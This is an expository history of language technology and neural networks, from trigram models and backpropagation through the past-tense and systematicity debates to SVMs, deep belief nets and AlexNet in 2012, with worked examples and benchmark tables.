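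In one of Church's examples, a trigram model choosing the next word in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" uses only *wooden cabinet*, so it cannot determine that the verb should be *are*. Methods that add up a weight for each word, including naive Bayes, cannot represent XOR, a limitation they share with the perceptron. Church encountered this problem in comments that AT&T's operators had collected. A term like "Mickey Mouse" was unfavorable to AT&T if it described the company and favorable if it described a competitor, so no single weight for the term could be right in both cases.

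Church himself gives one of the best replies, which is that engineers' attempts to handle long-distance links between words usually fixed a few rare sentences and broke more of the common ones. Liberman is more optimistic about the science. He argues that many small improvements had made speech recognition and translation usable without any great breakthrough, and that these tools would let linguists study language on a new scale. Abney (2010), in *Data-Intensive Experimental Linguistics*, denies that computational linguistics is a branch of linguistics. If he is right, students of computational linguistics may not need much linguistic theory, but they still need to know when their methods will fail.

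Church's advice on teaching is sound, and following it would take a few lectures. His account of a pendulum swinging between data and theory every twenty years is less convincing, because he drew the curve "to make a point" instead of fitting it to data. He suggested that theory might return in the 2010s, but the field moved to neural networks.

### Useless knowledge or expensive rules?

IBM's researchers had a strong incentive to show that statistics could work without linguistics, but they kept adding linguistic knowledge to Candide, their translation system. This doesn't fit well with the claim that such knowledge was useless. Before translating, Candide replaced French verb forms with the infinitive and a tense marker, so that it didn't have to learn *parle* and *parlent* as unrelated words. It also rearranged *my aunt's pen* to match the word order of *le stylo de ma tante*, and translated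 names and numbers by rule.

Some of that linguistic knowledge did add little. Jelinek's group hoped that knowing whether the preceding words were nouns or verbs would help predict the next word, but it didn't. More elaborate language models gave small gains that were hardly worth the effort once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. But these results concern particular additions to a model that already had plenty of data.

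The case against hand-written rules was mainly about labor. People had to keep writing dictionary entries for a rule-based translator and checking how they interacted, much as DEC had to keep maintaining the rules in XCON. IBM could extend Candide with more translated text and machine time, both of which were getting cheaper. For that reason, a sensible funder in the mid-1990s would have moved money toward statistics but kept the rules for languages that lacked a large supply of translated text, such as bilingual parliamentary records.

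## Neural networks return and symbolic researchers object, 1982 to 1995

While IBM's group was counting trigrams, other researchers went back to neural networks. Widrow at Stanford and Rosen at SRI had given up in the 1960s because they couldn't train a middle layer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train one, called backpropagation. Within two years, linguists and philosophers objected that these networks could not explain language or thought. Researchers have since tested most of these objections on much better networks.

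### Training the middle layer

Rosenblatt's rule could not correct a middle unit, which has no known correct answer. Backpropagation instead works out how much the final error would change if a weight changed slightly. This requires smooth units. The old threshold units jumped from 0 to 1, so a slightly larger weight usually had no effect. Olazaran explains that Rumelhart's group replaced the jump with an S-shaped curve,

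*o* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ⁿ),

where *n* is the weighted sum of the inputs minus the threshold. The slope of this curve is *o*(1 − *o*), which is largest when *o* is 0.5, so undecided units change most.

Take a network with two inputs *x*ᵢ, two middle units with outputs *h*ⱼ, and one output unit. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ lead into the middle units and the weights *v*ⱼ lead out of them. If *t* is the correct answer, the error is *E* = ½(*t* − *o*)². Changing *v*ⱼ changes *n*, which changes *o*, which changes *E*. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these three rates of change:

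∂*E*/∂*v*ⱼ = ∂*E*/∂*o* × ∂*o*/∂*n* × ∂*n*/∂*v*ⱼ = −(*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*) × *h*ⱼ.

A weight in the first layer affects the error through a longer chain, where *n*ⱼ is the middle unit's own sum:

∂*E*/∂*w*ᵢⱼ = ∂*E*/∂*o* × ∂*o*/∂*n* × ∂*n*/∂*h*ⱼ × ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*n*ⱼ × ∂*n*ⱼ/∂*w*ᵢⱼ
= −(*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*) × *v*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ) × *x*ᵢ.

The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

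Suppose this network is learning XOR, which a single unit cannot compute. Both middle units start with weights of 1 from each input, and their thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5. The output unit has weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. When both inputs are on, the middle units give 0.82 and 0.62, and the output is 0.42 but should be 0. The first two factors of the chain multiply to 0.104. For the second middle unit, the remaining factors are −1, 0.235 and 1, so the derivative is −0.024. With a step size of 1, both weights into that unit rise by 0.024, and the weights into the first middle unit fall by 0.015. After the program corrects all six weights and three thresholds, the output is 0.37.

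The correction pushes the second middle unit toward detecting when both inputs are on, a role nobody specified, because that unit's output lowers the final output. Many such corrections can produce a network like the one below, with first-layer weights that are all 6, middle thresholds of 3 and 9, and an output unit with weights of 8 and −8 and a threshold of 4.

| Inputs | First middle unit | Second middle unit | Output | Correct answer |
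|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |

Backpropagation takes little computation because the derivatives for different weights share most of their factors. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every weight, whereas changing the weights one at a time would mean running the network again for each. However, backpropagation has no equivalent of Rosenblatt's convergence theorem. Training can stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error but a very different set of weights would do better.

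### Earlier discoverers

Control engineers had used the same mathematics long before 1986. Paul Werbos told Olazaran that as a Harvard doctoral student in 1970 or 1971, he had shown Minsky the idea as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky hadn't been very interested. Minsky remembered Werbos and called the idea "certainly trivial". He said he had thought it impractical because computers were slow and such methods usually got stuck.

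In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training layered networks. A Harvard scientist told him that it was clear and would work, but wasn't important enough for a doctorate. Werbos instead used the method to forecast nationalism, as the political scientist Karl Deutsch had suggested, and his 1974 thesis mentioned neural networks only in passing. In the early 1980s he asked Charles Smith at MIT to fund work on networks. Smith turned him down, but later helped to fund Rumelhart's group. Werbos suspects that his idea reached the group by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of him. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France published similar methods in 1985, apparently independently.

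Olazaran concludes, probably rightly, that Werbos lacked the allies to overcome resistance. Minsky's doubts about speed were reasonable for large networks in 1971, but they were a poor reason not to try small ones. A training rule existed by 1974, and a modest grant would have paid for a test.

### Other reasons for the revival

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories. Every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when a unit is on and −1 when it is off, the network has an "energy" of

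*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ,

added up over all pairs of units. Each unit switches only if that lowers the energy, so the network must eventually settle. Hopfield chose the weights so that it settled into stored patterns, which meant that it could restore a whole memory from a damaged part. A network of 100 units could hold about 15 memories before recall became unreliable. That is not much, but physicists already knew the mathematics from the study of magnets, and many of them took up the subject.

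Psychologists came to networks for another reason. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people, who are neither quicker nor more precise than computers, are so much better at recognizing objects and understanding language. The usual answer in AI was that computers lacked the right software. The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group proposed that many simple units working at once were a better starting point. Thomas and McClelland (2007) treat the group's two 1986 volumes as the point when connectionism took formal shape.

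Cheaper computers also helped, though computing time was still scarce. One model in those volumes took 260 hours to train. Disappointment with hand-written rules may have brought in more people after the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, but it can't have started the revival, because companies were just beginning to buy expert systems in 1982.

### A network learns the past tense

That 260-hour model became the center of the dispute over language. Children learning English often say *came* and *went* at first, then *comed* and *goed*, and later return to the correct forms. They also add *-ed* to invented verbs. Linguists took this as evidence that children learn a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland argued that behavior can follow a rule that isn't stored anywhere. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls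 of wax pressing on each other.

Their network turned a verb's sounds into its past tense. It could not process the sounds in order, so they represented each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. *Cat*, for example, becomes the start of the word plus *ca*, then *cat*, then *at* plus the end. A separate unit for every possible triple would have required about two billion connections, so they used 460 input units and 460 output units, each for a combination of features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain kind. The network had no middle layer. It learned with Rosenblatt's rule rather than backpropagation, with some randomness added to the units.

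Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on 10 very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each verb 10 times. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 rounds the network favored forms like *gived*, and then it slowly recovered, much as children do.

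They also tested 86 verbs that the network had never seen. It produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, alongside *weeped* and *clinged*. The results for the 72 regular verbs were mixed:

| Strong responses | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland emphasized the 60 verbs for which the correct form was among the network's strong responses. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince instead counted the failures and found 24, including *membled* for *mailed* and no answer for *jump*. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children also make mistakes, and that in a well-known experiment children gave invented verbs the regular ending only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children grow up, and that no adult is stumped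 by the past tense of *soak*. Adults are the fairer comparison for the network's final state, which it reached after training on each verb at least 190 times.

### What Pinker and Prince objected to

The most damaging objection concerned the network's apparent success in imitating children. The dip in its performance came when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added hundreds of mostly regular verbs to its training. They justified this by pointing to the rapid growth of children's vocabularies, but Pinker and Prince cited studies that found no such jump in the share of regular verbs among those children hear and use. If those studies were right, the training schedule had produced the pattern the model was supposed to explain.

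Other objections concerned the network's design. The words *slit* and *silt* share no triples, though they differ only in the order of two sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but the two words have exactly the same triples. The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning *brag* into *garb*, as easily as it could learn rules that real languages use. Because it received only sounds, it had to give *ring* and *wring* the same past tense.

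Pinker and Prince traced several of these failures to one cause. A rule such as "add *-ed* to the stem" has a variable, "stem", that can stand for any verb. The network had only associations between particular sounds, so it could fail on a verb that sounded unlike the ones it was trained on. Pinker and Prince accepted that a better network might succeed. But they argued that if its designers had to build in the distinctions that linguists make, the network would implement rules and give no reason to discard them.

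Still, they praised the model as a "tour de force" and admitted that no equally explicit rule-based model existed to compare it with. Their strongest results were therefore evidence against one network, but did not yet show that rules would predict children's speech better.

### The past tense with modern networks

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried again with an encoder-decoder, a design developed for translation. One network reads the sounds in order while keeping a running record of them, and a second writes the past tense one sound at a time, so the model doesn't need triples. They used 4,039 verbs, held back a tenth for testing, and compared the network with a program that learns explicit rules from examples.

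| Percentage correct | Rule learner | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs, unseen | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Irregular verbs, seen in training | 0.0 | 97.6 |
| Irregular verbs, unseen | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| All unseen verbs | 94.5 | 95.1 |

The lead on all unseen verbs is only two or three verbs. More importantly, one network learned both the regular pattern and nearly all the exceptions. On unseen irregular verbs, its only mistakes were to make them regular, as people do, with forms such as *throwed*. Unlike the 1986 model, it never produced *ated*.

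The objection about children held up better. Kirov and Cotterell kept the training verbs the same throughout, and individual verbs wavered between right and wrong forms, as some researchers had observed in children, but there was no clear overall dip in accuracy. Their network also couldn't tell *write* from *right* by sound. Adding a marker for each word easily fixes this, but it supplies the distinction between words that Pinker and Prince had said was missing.

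Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network predicted people's choices for invented verbs slightly better than the rule learner did. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, checked this by training the same network 20 times from different random starting weights. Accuracy on real verbs stayed near the maximum every time. The correlation with people's choices of regular forms for invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kirov and Cotterell had reported a figure near the top of that range.

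Different people also give different answers, so Corkery and colleagues next treated 50 trained networks as 50 participants and pooled their responses. The older rule learner still matched the human data better on six of eight measures. Stopping training early improved the match, but at that point the networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. The objection that networks can't learn the past tense therefore applied to the 1986 network, though it was still an open question in 2019 whether networks learn it as people do.

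McClelland and Patterson also use human behavior to argue for networks. They argue that a symbolic rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of how a verb sounds, whereas children learn the regular form gradually and the sound of a verb affects their answers. This is good evidence against a single all-purpose rule, but weaker evidence against the rule learner in these tests, which gives different rules different strengths and so also predicts that sound will matter.

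In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues examined how GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, turns invented adjectives into nouns ending in *-ness* or *-ity*. Rules and comparison with similar known words predicted its choices equally well where English is regular, but comparison predicted them much better where English varies. This supports Rumelhart and McClelland's view, at least for networks, that a system can produce regular behavior without a stored rule. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the original debate, but noted that language researchers had adopted Rumelhart and McClelland's emphasis on statistical patterns.

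### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection in 1988, aimed at every connectionist theory of the mind. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. People's abilities to think related thoughts come together. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is systematicity.
2. A theory of the mind must explain why this is so, and not merely allow for it.
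3. If thoughts are built from reusable parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged, systematicity follows.
4. A network can have one of these abilities without the other, so being a network does not explain systematicity.
5. A network with the reusable parts and processes described in step 3 is a way of building a symbolic system.
6. Connectionism therefore either fails to explain thought or describes how the brain carries out symbolic processes.

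The conclusion would still leave networks useful as technology. It denies only that they could replace symbols in a theory of the mind.

Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, replied that a network can represent structure without containing separate symbols. In a simple example, (1, 0) stands for John and (0, 1) for Mary, while (1, 0) also stands for the role of lover and (0, 1) for the role of loved. Multiplying each of a person's numbers by each of a role's numbers puts that person in that role. Adding the results for both people gives 1, 0, 0, 1 for "John loves Mary" and 0, 1, 1, 0 for "Mary loves John". Less tidy starting numbers would spread every thought across all the units, but a network could still recover who loves whom by simple arithmetic.

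Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that the representation of John is not really a part of such a pattern, so it can't cause the next thought. They added that nothing forces a network to use these patterns. This second point is stronger because Smolensky had shown that networks can be systematic, but not that they must be. But it applies to symbolic programs too, since a programmer can easily write a rule that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects the reverse. To get systematicity, both sides need a further assumption about how the system came to be organized as it is, and for a network that assumption has to concern learning.

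### SCAN and what came after it

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed the dispute with an experiment. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left twice", each paired with the actions it calls for. They trained several kinds of encoder-decoder network on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

| Commands held back for the test | Best network's score |
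|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those requiring more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands using "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands using "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had seen "jump" by itself many times in training, along with "walk twice" and "run twice", but they almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. "Turn left" was easier because its action is also part of other commands, such as "walk left". Some mistakes were very unlike a person's. For example, one network got "jump right and turn left twice" correct but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

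Lake and Baroni conceded that a network trained on "jump" only by itself may have too little evidence that the word works like "walk". Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could generalize, but they needed many examples where a person would need only one.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations of words that networks had already seen in many commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this test produced considerably more evidence of generalization, but the networks still hadn't learned the underlying rules. Convolutional networks, which process neighboring words together, did better on SCAN but also made unsystematic errors. In *Compositional generalization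 in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), a network that handled word order and word meaning separately improved substantially on the "jump" test. That success partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network's designers built in a distinction from symbolic theories of language.

Lake and Baroni's own later result is harder to explain that way. In 2017 they had suggested training a network on many tasks that share the same kind of rules, and in 2023 they reported doing so with a long series of small invented languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network had to infer them from a few examples instead of memorizing them. In a new language, people gave the systematic answer about four times in five, and the network did about as well. It also solved SCAN's "jump" test almost perfectly, though it still failed when the correct answer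 was longer than any in its training. Its design was standard, so the improvement came from the training.

Large language models have done well even on SCAN's length test. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model 14 worked examples that split commands into smaller ones, and it answered at least 99% of the test commands correctly. When the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead, it answered 16% correctly. People had supplied the method of splitting, so this shows that the model could apply a rule consistently, but not that it would find the rule by itself. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that in simpler tasks, larger networks and more data were enough to produce systematic generalization, provided the training examples covered the possible combinations well. When a network succeeded, they could use a linear formula to recover the parts of the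 task from its internal activity.

This last finding resembles Smolensky's proposal. A follower of Fodor could say that these networks have ended up carrying out symbolic processes, and the results don't rule that out, but nobody wrote the symbols into them. The prediction that training cannot make ordinary networks systematic has failed, though systematic thought may well need reusable parts.

### What critics could know by 1995

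Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel had already tried the right kind of design in 1995. Kirov and Cotterell describe their model as reading and writing words one sound at a time, like an encoder-decoder. It had a separate memory for irregular verbs but still couldn't fully learn German participles. The simple recurrent networks of the time, which pass their internal state from one step to the next, were hard to train. Lake and Baroni tested this type, and without later additions it got less than 1.5% right even on the random fifth of SCAN. The best score on the same test came from a design published in 1997.

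People who doubted in 1995 that neural networks could handle language had good evidence about the networks that existed then. A funder could reasonably have kept paying for rule-based linguistics and asked connectionists for better results on unseen words. But according to Corkery and colleagues, many linguists dismissed the whole approach after reading Pinker and Prince, who mainly criticized a network with no middle layer. Pinker and Prince had written that it was "not unthinkable" for a later network to overcome many of the flaws they found.

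## Neural networks lose favor and win it back, 1995 to 2012

Neural networks worked reasonably well in the late 1990s, but machine learning researchers lost interest in them because a newer method, the support vector machine (SVM), was about as accurate and much easier to analyze. Researchers returned to neural networks between 2006 and 2012. The most convincing results required more data and faster processors than anyone outside a few government laboratories had in the 1990s.

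### The widest gap

If one straight line separates two groups of points on a page, many others usually do too, and Rosenblatt's learning rule stops at the first one it reaches. An SVM finds the line down the middle of the widest empty strip between the groups. In the notation of *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, this means minimizing

½‖*w*‖² subject to *y*ᵢ((*x*ᵢ · *w*) + *b*) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*.

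Each *x*ᵢ is a list of numbers describing an example, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. *x*ᵢ · *w* is the weighted sum of the numbers, and *b* shifts the line. The strip is 2/‖*w*‖ wide, so the smallest weights that satisfy the conditions give the widest strip.

Suppose each example is a single number, with the first class at 1 and the second at 3. The solution is *w* = 1 and *b* = −2, which puts the boundary at 2 and makes the strip 2 wide. Adding another example of the second class at 10 does not change the solution. Only the examples on the edges of the strip, here 1 and 3, determine it, and they are called support vectors.

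A straight boundary can't handle XOR, but an SVM can add products of the inputs as extra inputs. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. For an image of 256 pixels, there are about 10¹⁶ products of up to seven pixels, far too many to list. The SVM doesn't have to list them because it only needs to compare examples with each other, and it can get the same result by raising one ordinary sum to a power. For example, to compare (1, 2) with (3, 4) by their products of two numbers, one could write out all the products, (1, 2, 2, 4) and (9, 12, 12, 16), then multiply matching entries and add them up to get 121. Squaring 1 × 3 + 2 × 4, which is 11, also gives 121.

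*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to overlapping classes by letting some examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty. This version still has a single best solution, which standard software can find. Backpropagation can stop at a different set of weights each time, and its users must also choose the number of layers and units.

An SVM also came with a bound on its error. Removing a training example that isn't a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so the SVM still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out, so the average error on new examples is at most the average number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. With 185 support vectors among 7,300 examples, that is about 2.5%, however many products the SVM uses. Strictly, the bound applies to an average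 over many possible training sets and to classes that don't overlap, but researchers had nothing as useful for networks with several layers.

### Level scores on handwritten digits

Cortes and Vapnik worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Yann LeCun's group was building networks to read handwriting, so both groups could use the same data. After Cortes and Vapnik straightened and smoothed the images of 2,000 digits from the US Postal Service, SVMs that used products of pixels got between 4.2% and 4.7% wrong. The best ordinary network with one middle layer got 6.6% wrong, and LeCun's specially designed LeNet1 got 5.1% wrong. The best SVM made only 18 fewer mistakes than LeNet1.

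LeNet1 was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Each unit in an early layer receives input from a small patch, such as 5 × 5 pixels. All the units that detect the same pattern share one set of weights, so the network can recognize a stroke anywhere after learning it in one place. An SVM has no such built-in assumptions about images, which makes its accuracy more impressive. It would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

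MNIST, a larger collection with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, became the standard benchmark. These are each method's lowest error rates at three points, among the results collected by Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, and others.

| | Convolutional network | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
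| 1998, with distorted copies of the training digits | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2002–2003, with distorted copies | 0.4% | 0.56% |

The SVM in the last row, from *Training invariant support vector machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002), held the record when they published it. The network that beat it made 42 mistakes to the SVM's 56, and Keysers calculated a 96% probability that the network was really better. But his list also has an SVM from Hitachi that reached a 0.42% error rate with careful preparation of the images. He thought the learning method mattered less than how each team dealt with variation in handwriting. He also warned that groups kept trying new settings on the same test digits, which makes everyone's scores look better than they are.

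SVMs therefore led only briefly on the larger collection. They had caught up with networks that specialists had refined for years, even though they had no built-in knowledge of images.

### Why deep networks learned slowly

LeNet's shared weights kept it small, but ordinary networks with many layers were hard to train. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analyzed the reason in 1991. Backpropagation finds the derivative for an early weight by multiplying together one factor for each later layer. Each factor is a weight times the slope of a unit's S-shaped curve, and that slope, *o*(1 − *o*), is never more than 0.25.

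Take a chain of ten units, one per layer, in which every weight is 1 and every slope has its maximum value. The derivative for the first weight contains nine more factors of 0.25 than the derivative for the last, so it is smaller by roughly

0.25⁹ = 1/262,144.

A correction that moves the last weight by 0.1 moves the first by about 0.0000004. This vanishing gradient problem leaves the early layers close to their random starting values, and the later layers have to work with whatever those values produce.

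Larger weights don't reliably keep the derivative from vanishing. If every weight is 8 and every slope is 0.25, each layer doubles the derivative, which grows 512-fold over nine layers and makes training unstable. But large weights also push units' outputs toward 0 or 1, where the curve is nearly flat. At an output of 0.98 the slope is about 0.02, so each layer multiplies the derivative by only 0.16 and it vanishes again. Real layers have many units, and the contributions of different paths through the network add up, so the shrinkage varies from one network to another. Still, in the 1990s deeper networks often did no better than shallow ones, and people could reasonably conclude that extra layers weren't worth the trouble.

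### Out of fashion, and who paid

In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s" but had fallen out of favor over the previous five years. In 2000, the organizers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted than papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines (SVMs) or Bayesian networks.

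That correlation is the best evidence about rejected papers, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced, because many of the strongest researchers may already have moved to other methods. Individual complaints are more specific. In 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from a major computer vision conference and wrote to the organizers that the reviewers had dismissed it even though it beat existing methods on standard tests. Another leading conference accepted the work the same year. One case shows that reviewers could be wrong, but not how often they were.

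Simard and colleagues thought researchers avoided neural networks because training one seemed to take "arcane black magic". The researchers who abandoned the field were mainly academics, and companies were less put off. Networks from LeCun's group were reading several million bank checks a day by 1998, and Simard's team worked at Microsoft.

Geoffrey Hinton had public support in Canada throughout. Sandusky's *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) recounts that Hinton joined the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) in 1987, soon after moving to the University of Toronto, and that Canada's science research council also supported him. In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They proposed both to study how the brain learns to see and to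 build computers that learn in similar ways. LeCun was an early member. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

CIFAR's money comes from the federal and provincial governments and from donors. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR funds programs for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once. CIFAR's page on the program, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, dates its first renewal to 2008. At that point, the program's best-known result was still a modest improvement in recognizing handwritten digits. CIFAR now presents the program as a triumph of foresight, but since it renews most programs, the 2008 decision may show little more than patience.

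### Training one layer at a time

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) reported that modest improvement. The researchers got around the vanishing gradient by training each layer separately before connecting it to the task. Their network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, followed by layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with 10 units for the labels.

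A single layer learns by trying to reproduce its input. Each unit in it switches on with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of the pixels. The program then runs the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the image, and uses the reconstruction to switch the units on or off again. It changes the weight between pixel *i* and unit *j* by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *η*(*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ),

where *p*ᵢⱼ is how often the two are on together with real images, *q*ᵢⱼ is how often they are on together with reconstructions, and *η* is a small step. If a pixel and a unit are on together for 30% of real images and 20% of reconstructions, the weight rises by 0.1*η*. No error signal has to travel through other layers. Once the first layer is ready, the program freezes it and treats its outputs as the images for the second layer.

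This stage, called pretraining, took a few hours per layer and left an error rate of 2.49%. Adjusting all the layers together reduced it to 1.25%, after about a week in total. Hinton and colleagues compared this with other methods that also had no knowledge of how pixels fit together:

| Method | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Deep belief net | 1.25% |
| SVM | 1.4% |
| Best backpropagation network | 1.51% |

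The lead over the SVM was 15 digits out of 10,000. When Hinton and colleagues trained their network for another six weeks, its error rate moved between 1.12% and 1.31%, so the lead was about the size of that variation. Convolutional networks trained with distorted images had reached 0.4% three years earlier. The error rate alone gave SVM users little reason to switch. The paper drew interest because it showed that a network with several large layers could learn at all, by a method that should also work for deeper ones. Groups around Bengio and LeCun published their own ways of pretraining layers the same year.

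### Speech changes minds in industry

Speech recognizers still used the hidden Markov models that Jelinek's group had developed. By 2009 most systems calculated how well a slice of sound fitted each state of the model by adding up bell-shaped curves. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton in Toronto used a pretrained deep network for this calculation and kept the rest of the system. They tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud, where a program has to identify each phone, or individual speech sound. The network got 23.0% of the phones wrong, down from 24.4% in the best comparable earlier result.

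TIMIT has only a few hours of speech, and many methods that work on small collections fail on ordinary conversation. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft showed that neural networks worked there too. They trained a network with seven middle layers on 309 hours of Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers. The network got 16.1% of the words wrong, compared with 23.6% for a well-tuned conventional system trained on the same recordings. A conventional system trained on more than 2,000 hours of speech still got 17.1% wrong.

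A reduction of nearly a third was far larger than the field's usual annual gains. It was also hard to explain away, because the two systems shared their training data and most of their other parts. In 2012 Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review reporting similar improvements on several tasks. IBM and Google had strong reasons to keep the systems they had spent years refining, so their agreement is stronger evidence than Hinton's enthusiasm.

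### The old method on a graphics card

Pretraining was by then the accepted explanation for why deep networks had started working. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether it was necessary by training ordinary networks without it, using plain backpropagation and no convolution. They used a graphics card, a processor that does many simple calculations at once for computer games, and it trained the networks about 40 times faster than a standard processor. Before each pass through MNIST, the program slightly rotated, stretched and bent every training digit, so a network almost never trained on the same image twice.

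| Middle layers | Weights, in millions | Error | Training time, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.49% | 23 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.46% | 44 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.41% | 67 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.35% | 115 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 0.44% | 108 |

A pretrained convolutional network that had also used distorted digits is the fair comparison, and its error rate was 0.39%. Cireşan and colleagues called their own 0.35% significantly better, but a difference of four digits is too small to show that. Their result matters because a much simpler method did at least as well. Vanishing gradients should have hurt the network with nine middle layers most, but even it learned, because the graphics card could make enough corrections to compensate for the small derivatives.

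The speech researchers found much the same. On TIMIT, networks with six layers got 22.4% of phones wrong with pretraining and 23.4% without it. On Switchboard, before some final refinements, Microsoft's seven-layer network got 17.1% of words wrong with pretraining and 17.4% without it. Pretraining helped a little, especially when labeled data was scarce, but it accounted for very little of the improvement over conventional systems.

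In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio removed most of the remaining need for pretraining. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a rectifier, which outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and zero if it is negative. The rectifier's slope is 1 when the sum is positive, so in the chain of ten units above, each layer's factor would be 1 instead of 0.25 and the derivative wouldn't shrink. With enough labeled examples, their networks did as well without pretraining as with it, so the idea that had brought researchers back in 2006 was now optional.

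### ImageNet, 2012

MNIST left little room for improvement by this time, since people misread about 0.2% of the digits. ImageNet was far harder. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid online workers to label them. From 2010 they ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program could give five answers for each test image, and the result counted as an error if none was correct.

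The winners in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. Their programs described each photograph with hand-designed measurements of edges and textures, then separated the categories with SVMs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. It used rectifiers and, during training, switched off a random half of the units in two of its layers for each image, so that no unit could rely too much on another. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

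AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which again used hand-designed measurements. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, two of which had first trained on additional ImageNet pictures, so its score slightly overstates the lead. With only the contest's own data, Krizhevsky's team got 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points better than the runner-up. That difference amounts to about 9,800 of the 100,000 test photographs, whereas earlier arguments over MNIST had been about differences of a dozen digits.

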